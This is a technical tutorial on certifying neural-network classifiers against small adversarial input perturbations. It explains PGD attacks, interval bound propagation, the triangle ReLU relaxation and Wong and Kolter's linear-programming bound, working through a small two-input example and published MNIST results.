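# Upper bounds on adversarial loss: certifying classifiers with interval bounds, convex relaxations and randomised smoothing

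## Worst-case loss and what an upper bound on it proves

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier misclassifies it. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained an ordinary neural network on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.07% of the test images, but 81.68% when an attacker could shift the brightness of each pixel by up to a tenth of its range.

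Researchers have repeatedly broken proposed defences against adversarial attacks. Wong and Kolter recall that attackers defeated many of the defence papers at one conference before the review period ended. A certificate avoids this cycle because it is a computed proof that no change to the input within a stated size alters the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. The proof requires an upper bound on the harm an attack can do, which three families of methods provide: interval bounds, convex relaxations and randomised smoothing.

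### Logits, margins and the perturbation ball

A classifier of this kind computes a score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Write s_i(x) for the logit of class i at input x, and y for the correct class. The margin against a wrong class i is

m_i(x) = s_y(x) − s_i(x),

and the prediction is correct when the margin is positive for every wrong class.

The perturbation ball is the set of inputs the attacker may choose from, usually all inputs x′ within distance ε of the original x under some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball is a box in which each pixel can move by at most ε, independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so within the same ε the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt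 and Liang, 2018) uses the ℓ∞ ball as a stand-in for "imperceptible", which is hard to define formally, and assumes an attacker who knows the whole network.

A loss function turns the logits and the correct class into a single number that is high when the classifier does badly. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in training, varies smoothly with the logits. The worst-case loss, or adversarial loss, is the maximum over the ball:

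worst-case loss at x = max of L(s(x′), y) over all x′ in the ball.

Under the 0-1 loss this maximum is 1 if the ball contains even one input that the classifier gets wrong.

### Attacks from below, certificates from above

The loss at any input in the ball is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so if an attacker finds an x′ in the ball with loss 1.3, the maximum is at least 1.3. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere in the ball, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, returns to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The loss can have many local peaks, so attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points and keep the highest loss they find.

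A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the example of a small network and an image of an "eight". They searched the ball of radius ε = 0.1 around the image using 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball then found an image that the network classified as a "two".

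A certificate needs an upper bound U on the loss over the whole ball, including points no attack has tried. If U is too low for a misclassification, the prediction is safe. If U is high, either the ball contains an adversarial example or the bound is loose, and we can't tell which from U alone. A verification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attacker can change. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that certifies nothing is sound. A complete method also certifies every prediction that no attacker can change. The fast bounds are sound but incomplete.

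Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right, and certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that it stays right under every perturbation within the given radius. Accuracy under the best possible attack lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD. Wong and Kolter trained a second MNIST network for certification. Its standard accuracy was 98.20%, its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 was 95.89%, and its certified accuracy at the same radius was 94.18%. No attack within that radius, including any invented later, can push accuracy on those test images below 94.18%. Together with the PGD result, this determines the accuracy under the best possible attack to within two percentage points.

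The gap can also be very large. The same method certified no images for the ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues tested a network that had been trained against PGD attacks and had only 1.34% error under PGD at ε = 0.1. Their solver, which is exact if it has enough time, could prove nothing useful about this network within the time limit, so the network may well be very robust without anyone having proved it.

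### The linear classifier, where the worst case is exact

For a linear classifier the two sides meet. Let each logit be s_i(x) = w_i · x, where w_i is the vector of weights for class i. (A constant added to each logit changes nothing below.) If the attacker adds a change δ, the wrong class gains on the right one by

(w_i − w_y) · δ,

which is a sum with one term per coordinate. In an ℓ∞ ball the attacker can choose each δ_j freely between −ε and ε, so the best choice is +ε where the weight difference is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each term then equals ε times the absolute weight difference, and the total is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w_i − w_y, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The smallest margin in the ball is therefore

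m_i(x) − ε‖w_i − w_y‖₁.

As Raghunathan and colleagues point out, the bound is tight because an actual input attains it. If the weight differences are 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the attacker can reduce the margin by up to 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, which is enough to overcome a margin of 0.3 but not one of 0.5. The formula helps explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the weight differences average 0.05 in absolute value, the attacker can reduce the margin by 3.92 without changing any pixel by more than 0.1. The same argument holds for an ℓ2 ball, with the Euclidean length of the weight difference in place of the ℓ1 norm.

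Replacing the weight difference in this formula with a neural network's gradient at x gives the fast gradient sign method, a well-known one-step attack. It does not give an upper bound, because the gradient changes as the input moves through the ball. Raghunathan and colleagues describe defences that made the gradient small at the training points but left the loss sharply curved nearby. These defences looked excellent under the linear estimate, but stronger attacks succeeded against them.

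### Why the exact answer is out of reach for ReLU networks

Most of the networks in this field use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, z). Here z is the unit's pre-activation, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. A ReLU is off when z is negative and on when z is positive, and it is unstable if z can take either sign within the ball. Once a verifier fixes every unstable ReLU as on or off, the network is linear on the part of the ball where those choices hold, and linear programming quickly finds the worst margin there. But n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, which was possible only because their solver avoided most of the splits into on and off cases.

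No algorithm is likely to remove the problem altogether. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some allowed input drives a ReLU network's output into a given range is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield efficient algorithms for all of them, and nobody has found one. They encoded a logical formula as a network. A clause "q1 or q2 or q3" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Adding up the clause values shows whether an assignment satisfies the whole formula.

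The original proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also allowed intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, fixed this and supplied a missing step in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. They showed that the problem stays hard even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, one output and inputs restricted to a box. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty does come from the on-or-off choices.

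*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is hard by turning any graph into a network whose largest output is the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute. Each vertex i has an input x_i between 0 and 1, and each edge between i and j has two units, ReLU(x_i − x_j) and ReLU(x_j − x_i), which add up to |x_i − x_j|. The network's output is the sum over all edges. This sum is convex in each input, so moving an input to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger output, never lowers the sum. Some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1. These inputs split the vertices into two groups, and the output is the number of edges between the groups. The largest possible number is the maximum cut, which is 2 for a triangle. Finding it by trying every assignment of 0s and 1s would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ evaluations for a graph with a thousand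 vertices.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every fast upper bound is therefore off by an arbitrarily large factor on some network. The paper also showed that brute-force enumeration of the network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible method, under a standard assumption about how long logical satisfiability problems take to solve.

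These are all worst-case results, and Soltanalian showed that the difficulty persists when random noise is added to every weight, disrupting any neat alignment among them. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the practical evidence is mixed. For a small MNIST network trained with a version of Wong and Kolter's method, the exact solver of Gowal and colleagues reached its ten-minute limit on only 3 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, and on 58 at ε = 0.3. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that challenging cases often remain infeasible within reasonable computing budgets, despite considerable progress in exact verification.

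### From margins to loss

Most methods for ReLU networks first bound the margins. A positive lower bound on every margin rules out misclassification, which is enough for a certificate. Training lowers a loss, so it also requires converting the margin bounds into a bound on that loss.

Cross-entropy allows this because of two properties. It is translation-invariant: adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged. One can therefore subtract the correct class's logit from all of them, which puts the correct class at 0 and each wrong class at −m_i. Cross-entropy is also monotone, in that it rises whenever a wrong class's logit rises. Written in margins, it is

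L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)), with the sum over the wrong classes.

Suppose each margin m_i is at least b_i throughout the ball. Replacing every m_i with b_i cannot lower the expression, so log(1 + Σ exp(−b_i)) is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter prove the same for any loss with these two properties.

This step can itself loosen the bound when there are more than two classes, because different margins may reach their minimum at different inputs. Suppose the worst inputs in a ball have margins (1, 3) and (3, 1) against two wrong classes. The loss at either one is about 0.35. The bound combines the two minima into (1, 1), which no input attains, and comes to about 0.55. Certification is unaffected because it checks the sign of each margin separately.

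Randomised smoothing does not go through this step. It bounds only the 0-1 loss, and only with high probability.

### A network small enough to check by hand

One small network will serve for comparing the deterministic bounds. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], so the ball is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). There are two classes. The wrong class scores

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

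and the right class always scores 2.7. At the centre f is 0 and the margin is 2.7.

Both ReLUs are unstable, so there are four cases. With both on, f = 2·x1. With only the first on, f = x1 + x2, and with only the second on, f = x1 − x2. With both off, f = 0. None of these exceeds 2 inside the square, and f reaches 2 at (1, 1), so the true maximum is 2. The smallest margin is 0.7, so no point in the square is misclassified. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.07 at the centre and about 0.40 in the worst case. A misclassification would need a loss of more than log 2, about 0.69.

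PGD can fail even on this example. In the quarter of the square where x1 is below −|x2|, both units are off and the gradient is zero, so a run that starts there never moves and reports f = 0. From almost any other starting point, it climbs to 2. Both results are only lower bounds on the maximum of f, and no number of runs would prove that f stays below 2.7. Any upper bound on f below 2.7 does prove it, so each method needs a bound in the narrow gap between 2 and 2.7.

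## Interval bounds: carrying a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the upper bound that takes the least computation. It tracks a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value over the perturbation ball. An ℓ∞ ball suits IBP well because each input coordinate already has its own interval, from x_j − ε to x_j + ε. IBP uses these intervals to compute one for every unit in the first layer, uses those for the second layer, and continues to the output. The intervals at each layer form a box that contains every combination of values the layer can produce.

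### The algorithm

An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. Gowal and colleagues describe each incoming interval by its centre μ, the midpoint, and its radius r, half its width. The outgoing intervals then have

new centre = Wμ + b and new radius = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the linear classifier's worst case again, with r_j in place of ε for input j, so the interval for a single output of a single affine layer is exact.

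Activations such as ReLU never decrease as their input rises, so an interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which is again exact for each unit.

At the output, Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the margin, which is the right logit minus a wrong one. The margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, with weights w_y − w_i, so they can compute its interval directly. Bounding each logit separately and subtracting the wrong logit's highest value from the right logit's lowest can give a looser bound, because it ignores that the logits depend on the same hidden units. Suppose the right logit is h + 0.5 and the wrong one is h, with h between 0 and 1. Their separate intervals are [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], which give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, even though the margin is 0.5 for every h.

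Each affine layer needs two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|, whereas an ordinary evaluation needs one. IBP therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) notes that if all the weights are non-negative, the calculation simplifies to evaluating each layer at the lower and upper ends of its input intervals.

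### The bound on the small network

In the running example, x1 and x2 both have centre 0 and radius 1. Each pre-activation has weights of size 1 on both inputs, so its radius is 2.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] each | [−2, 2] each |
| The two ReLU outputs | [0, 2] each | [0, 2] each |
| f, their sum | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| Margin, 2.7 − f | [−1.3, 2.7] | [0.7, 2.7] |

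The bound of 4 is above 2.7, so IBP can't certify this prediction, even though it is safe. IBP's upper bound on the cross-entropy loss is about 1.54, while the true worst case is about 0.40.

Every interval is exact until the last step. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so a sum of 4 would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at once. IBP doesn't track that both units depend on x2. More generally, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the box can contain combinations of values that are possible for each unit separately but that the network can't produce together. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates this with the simplest case, x − x with x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [−1, 1].

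All the error in the running example comes from x2. If x2 varies only within a strip of width w, the IBP bound on f is 2 + w. Cutting the square into four strips of width 0.5 lowers the bound to 2.5 on each, which is enough to certify the prediction. Splitting doesn't scale to images, because even halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

### How the error grows with depth

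The pairs of pre-activations that the example network can produce form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). IBP replaces this diamond with the square around it, which has twice the area. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this square, and IBP would enlarge that layer's output in turn. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

Repeated rotation shows how interval bounds can loosen from one layer to the next. The smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long as the square's. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and boxing it again multiplies the side length by √2 once more. After eight such rotations, every point is back where it started, but the box's sides are 16 times as long as the original square's.

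The growth is faster in higher dimensions. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, studied linear layers that apply random orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections) to n units. Each layer multiplies the sides of the IBP box by about √(2n/π), but the smallest box around the true set grows by that factor only once, regardless of depth. With 100 units the factor is about 8, so after five layers the IBP box is about 4,000 times as wide as the smallest box.

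Orthogonal maps are a special case, but Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derived exactly how much wider the IBP box is than necessary for any network of linear layers. The smallest box around the true outputs has radius |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε, and the IBP box has radius |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the first formula but not in the second, which takes absolute values before multiplying. For two layers, the formulas agree on every input box only if all paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. Non-negative weights guarantee this. The running example violates it, because x2 affects f positively through one unit and negatively through the other.

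Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the first radius to the second the tightness. For a two-layer linear network with random initial weights, it falls in proportion to 1/√width and is about 0.056 with 500 hidden units. It also falls exponentially with depth, so six layers of that width have a tightness below 0.0002. Ordinary training doesn't fix this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a ReLU network trained against PGD attacks had a tightness of 0.001, measured for very small balls. Training on the interval bounds instead gave a tightness of 0.803 but lower standard accuracy.

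The width of the box is separate from its tightness. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated that under a common scheme for choosing initial weights, the average interval width grows by a factor of √n/4 at a ReLU network layer with n inputs. In their largest layer, with 32,768 inputs, the factor was 45.25. Smaller initial weights prevent this growth but don't change the tightness, because the true box shrinks too.

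Avoiding the wrapping effect requires a richer description than a box. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which writes each unit as a weighted sum of shared variables. For example, if every variable lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the sum of 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z in [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic first simplifies the sum to 2 + z and gets the exact range, [1, 3]. It stays exact through any number of affine layers and loses accuracy only at unstable ReLUs, each of which it replaces with a linear function plus a new error variable.

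### Recurrent layers and very long inputs

A recurrent layer reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates a stored vector, its state, by the rule h_t = T_t h_{t−1} + u_t, so a longer input acts like a deeper network. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found that whether IBP remains informative for arbitrarily long texts depends on what the update does to a box.

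In Mamba, a sequence model with a fixed-size state, the update multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own factor between 0 and 1. This maps boxes to boxes, so once IBP has intervals for the factors and the additions u_t, repeating the update adds no further looseness. Xie and Alanwar tested small two-layer models of this kind on film reviews, with licence text in front as padding. They measured the ratio of the margin lost under IBP to the loss of margin that the gradient predicts for a tiny perturbation. Lengthening the padding from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed this ratio only by factors between 0.69 and 1.06. The ratio was large at every length, ranging from 508 to 178,000 in models with ordinary training, because the intervals IBP computes for each step are so loose.

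Other recurrent layers rotate their state, so the wrapping effect returns at every token. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which each update rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of about 0.85. If each input can vary by ε, the true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero, but the IBP box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and has a radius of more than 22,000ε after 50 steps. A disk is a better shape for this layer because rotation leaves it unchanged. In two trained models with rotating states, the interval bounds overflowed double precision on almost every review once the padding reached 1,024 tokens. Disks certified the same models on 89% and 93.5% of reviews even in the limit of infinite padding, although only for perturbations of 10⁻⁸.

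In LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs whose updates depend on the state itself, the interval bounds can expand even while the true states move closer together. In the trained models, IBP certified nothing when the perturbed token was 128 or more positions before the end of the sequence.

### What intervals can and cannot prove

These failures concern particular networks, and a different network might compute the same function with tighter intervals. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that exactly compute a function equal to 1 up to x = 0, falling in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and staying there. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

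A second ReLU can remove the excess. The expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) computes the same function. For x between 0 and 5, the inner ReLU has the interval [0, 5], the subtraction gives [−4, 1], and the outer ReLU clips this to [0, 1].

Baader and colleagues used clipping to prove that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region in a way that keeps IBP accurate. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a network whose IBP output limits, for every box in the region, are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f over that box. The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a clipped network for each, so that no slice can add more than δ/2 to the error. For any box, at most two slices add error to each limit, so each limit is off by at most δ.

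In principle, then, every accurate and robust network has a counterpart that IBP can certify with about the same accuracy. The theorem gives no way to train this counterpart and no useful limit on its size. The construction places local bumps on a grid, which for an MNIST image has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells at ten steps per pixel.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict this. In their dataset, the points −2 and 2 on a line have the label −1, and 0 has the label +1. The sign of a network's output is its prediction. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each one at every radius below 1, but they showed that IBP cannot prove this for all three points with any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 −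 |x|, is robust at all these radii. But at radius r around 0, IBP gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r on its output, when the true minimum is 1 − r, so the proof fails from r = 0.5 onwards.

Such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output would be 0 at both −1 and 1. They prove that when a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, the IBP output for some interval strictly between them also includes that value. Some ball around 0 with a radius below 1 contains this interval. The IBP output for that ball therefore includes 0, and IBP can't prove that the network's output is positive there.

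The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues allow a small error and Mirman and colleagues allow none. A network made of two clipped steps shows the difference. One step rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from −1 − w to −1 + w, the other falls from 2 to 0 as x goes from 1 − w to 1 + w, and the output is their sum minus 3. IBP is exact on each step but treats them as independent when it adds them. It proves all three labels at every radius below 1 − w/2, which is 0.99 for w = 0.02. At radius 0.995 around 0, either step can drop to 1.25, so IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5. The true minimum is 0.25, because the two steps are never both below 2 at the same x. A smaller w brings the provable radius closer to 1, but no single network reaches every radius below 1. The true margin shrinks to zero at the boundary, so any fixed error eventually exceeds it.

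Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, showed that if a function of one variable is made of straight segments and only rises or only falls, some ReLU network computes it with exact IBP bounds on every interval. They also showed that no ReLU network does this for |x|, which falls and then rises.

The impossibility also depends on inputs being real numbers. Computers use a finite set of floating-point numbers, so there is a largest radius below 1. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that floating-point networks can match the rounded version of any function with exact interval bounds.

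Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10 between certified accuracy, then about 60%, and standard accuracy, above 95%. The three-point theorem only weakly supports this explanation, because researchers certify at a fixed radius, and a suitable network exists for any radius short of the boundary.

Their second theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The network must output −1 and +1 alternately at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, and IBP must prove that the sign holds within α of each point. This is impossible for any α up to 1 once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points for α = 0.5. Each change in the output's direction needs more ReLUs, and a ReLU, once on, stays on for all the points beyond. The ReLUs' slopes largely cancel in the true output but add up in the interval, so the bound at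 one end of the row becomes too wide. A network with one hidden layer can still classify all the points robustly, but it has no second ReLU layer to clip the intervals.

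## Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound

Interval bounds are loose mostly because they ignore how units that share inputs depend on each other. Wong and Kolter account for this dependence by treating every affine layer exactly and approximating only the unstable ReLUs. The search for the worst input then becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. Solvers can find the exact minimum, but far too slowly for training, so the method bounds it with one backward pass through a modified network.

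### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Suppose an unstable ReLU has pre-activation z and output h, and z lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0. The graph of h against z is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing this graph is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its sides give three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

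The last one is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), with a slope of u/(u − l). A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the ball needs no triangle, because h = z or h = 0 is already linear.

The triangle allows outputs above the true one, and the excess is largest at z = 0, where it can reach −ul/(u − l). With limits of −2 and 2 the excess can reach 1, but with −0.1 and 2 it stays below 0.1. The quality of the final bound therefore depends on how many ReLUs are unstable and how tight their limits are.

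One can also reach the triangle from an exact description of the ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, and h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces h = z, and setting d = 0 forces h = 0. The relaxation lets d take any value from 0 to 1, so a unit can in effect be partly on. For a given z, h can then be largest when its two upper limits are equal, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value into either limit gives the top side of the triangle.

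Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used the same triangle to speed up an exact solver, but that solver still searched through the on-or-off choices, which Wong and Kolter's method doesn't do. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU is tighter than the triangle, although a relaxation of several ReLUs together can be. Many verifiers still use linear relaxations, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) constructs them for smooth activations by fitting a piecewise-linear function and shifting it until it encloses the true curve.

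### The linear program

The program's variables are the perturbed input x′ and the values z and h of every unit. Its constraints are:

- x_j − ε ≤ x′_j ≤ x_j + ε for each input coordinate;
- z = Wh + b for each affine layer, with x′ in place of h in the first layer;
- h = z for a ReLU that is always on, h = 0 for one that is always off, and the three triangle inequalities for an unstable one.

The linear program minimises the margin against one wrong class. Any input in the ball, together with the values it produces in the network, satisfies all the constraints, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the margin.

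In the running example both pre-activations have limits of −2 and 2, so each ReLU output is at most half its input plus 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

IBP gave 4, and the true maximum is 2. The linear program improves on IBP because x2 now cancels. Its bound is still loose because the triangle relaxation lets each ReLU output 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where each actually outputs 1. The lower bound on the margin is 2.7 − 3 = −0.3, so the prediction is still uncertified. If the correct class always scored 3.5, this bound would certify the prediction and IBP would not.

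Solving such programs exactly takes a very long time. Finding the tightest values of l and u also requires solving linear programs, and Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 units needs about 10,000 of them per image. At roughly ten seconds each, ten images take about 11 days. Salman and colleagues ran their experiments on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years. Even when l and u are known, an MNIST image needs nine programs, one for each wrong class. At the same speed, 100 passes over the 60,000 training images would take about 17 years.

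### A bound from one backward pass

Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, that provides bounds without solving the original. Multiplying each inequality by a non-negative number and adding the results gives a new inequality that every point the program allows also satisfies. If the multipliers make everything cancel except the margin and a constant, the new inequality gives a lower bound on the margin. These multipliers are a feasible solution of the dual. The best feasible solution gives the program's exact minimum, and any other gives a weaker but valid bound. The calculation for the running example used this method, with a multiplier of 1 on the top side of each triangle and on x1 ≤ 1.

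Wong and Kolter showed that a pass much like backpropagation, the backward sweep that computes gradients in training, produces a feasible dual solution. The pass starts at the logits with a weight of +1 on the wrong class and −1 on the right one, and works back towards the input:

- At an affine layer it multiplies the weights by the transpose of W, exactly as backpropagation does.
- At a ReLU that is always on it leaves the weight unchanged, and at one that is always off it sets the weight to 0.
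- At an unstable ReLU it multiplies a positive weight by u/(u − l) and a negative weight by α, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

Salman and colleagues show that the same algorithm follows from repeated substitution, which explains the rule for unstable ReLUs. The weights measure how much each unit contributes to the wrong class's lead over the right one. If a unit's output increases the lead, the worst case is a high output, so the top side of the triangle replaces h. If it reduces the lead, the worst case is a low one, so h is replaced by the line αz, which never rises above the ReLU when α is between 0 and 1. Once the substitutions reach the input, a linear function of x′ bounds the lead, and its maximum over the ball is known exactly.

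Write v for the weights on a layer's pre-activations and g for the weights that arrive at the input. The lower bound on the margin is then

J = −Σ v·b − g·x − ε‖g‖₁ + Σ l·max(0, v),

where the first sum covers all affine layers and the last covers the unstable ReLUs. In the running example, the weights on the two ReLU outputs are both 1. Halving them gives v = ½ for each pre-activation, and the input weights are g = (1, 0).

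| Term | What it accounts for | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| −Σ v·b | The constants in the affine layers | 2.7 |
| −g·x | The original input | 0 |
| −ε‖g‖₁ | The attacker's best move within the ball | −1 |
| Σ l·max(0, v) | The space the triangles add above the ReLUs | −2 |
| J | Lower bound on the margin | −0.3 |

The first three terms are the worst-case margin of a linear classifier. The relaxation adds the last term, which loosens the bound. This term is zero when no ReLU is unstable, and the bound is then exact.

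The bound is valid for every choice of α, so one could search for the values that make J largest. Wong and Kolter instead fix α = u/(u − l), which multiplies positive and negative weights by the same factor and makes the whole pass linear. The lower line is then parallel to the top side of the triangle. In the running example, no ReLU has a negative weight, so the pass still reaches the program's exact minimum. A lower bound on f is looser under this choice. With α = ½ it is the minimum of x1, which is −1, although the full program and IBP both give the correct value of 0. Later methods adjust α for each unit.

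### Finding the limits l and u

The backward pass needs limits for every ReLU before it can start. For the first layer, the formula for linear classifiers gives them exactly, as in IBP. For a unit in the second layer, we can treat its pre-activation as the network's output and use the same method to bound it from both sides. Each later layer uses the limits from all the layers before it. Because the fixed α makes the pass linear, Wong and Kolter's algorithm can store the weight matrices and extend them one layer at a time, instead of running a new backward pass for every unit.

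These limits can be far tighter than layer-by-layer intervals, which use only the previous layer's bounds. Wong and Kolter compared the two on a network with random weights, two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two logits. At ε = 0.05, the first logit's true range was 1.81 to 1.85, and their relaxation matched it closely. Layer-by-layer intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47, more than 600 times as wide. At ε = 0.25, the relaxation was much looser too, because more ReLUs were unstable.

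Two parts of the computation take most of the time. The norm ‖g‖₁ takes absolute values before adding, so the algorithm must compute the separate effect of each input coordinate on each unit. It does this by passing an identity matrix through the network, which amounts to one pass per input coordinate, or 784 passes for an MNIST image. The term that contains l needs a further pass for every unstable ReLU, starting from that ReLU's layer. In the worst case, the total amount of computation grows with the square of the number of units. Wong and Kolter considered this completely infeasible for ImageNet, whose photographs each have 150,528 input coordinates at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels.

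### Training on the bound

Putting the bound J for each wrong class into cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which Wong and Kolter call the robust loss. For the running example it is about 0.85, between IBP's 1.54 and the true 0.40. Automatic differentiation works through the whole calculation, including l and u, so gradient descent can minimise the robust loss instead of the ordinary loss. Training at ε = 0.1 got stuck from some random starting weights, but Wong and Kolter fixed every such case they saw by starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it to 0.1 in even steps over the first half of training.

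The table repeats their MNIST results for comparison with those on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and HAR, a dataset for recognising human activities from smartphone sensors. The last column is 100% minus the certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | Training | Test error | Error under PGD | Certified bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
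| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Robust loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Robust loss | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, ε = 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR, ε = 0.05 | Robust loss | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

Training for the guarantee raises ordinary test error by less than one percentage point on MNIST but more than doubles it on Fashion-MNIST. The only other certified bound for MNIST at the time was 35%, from the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units. It took about five hours to train on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

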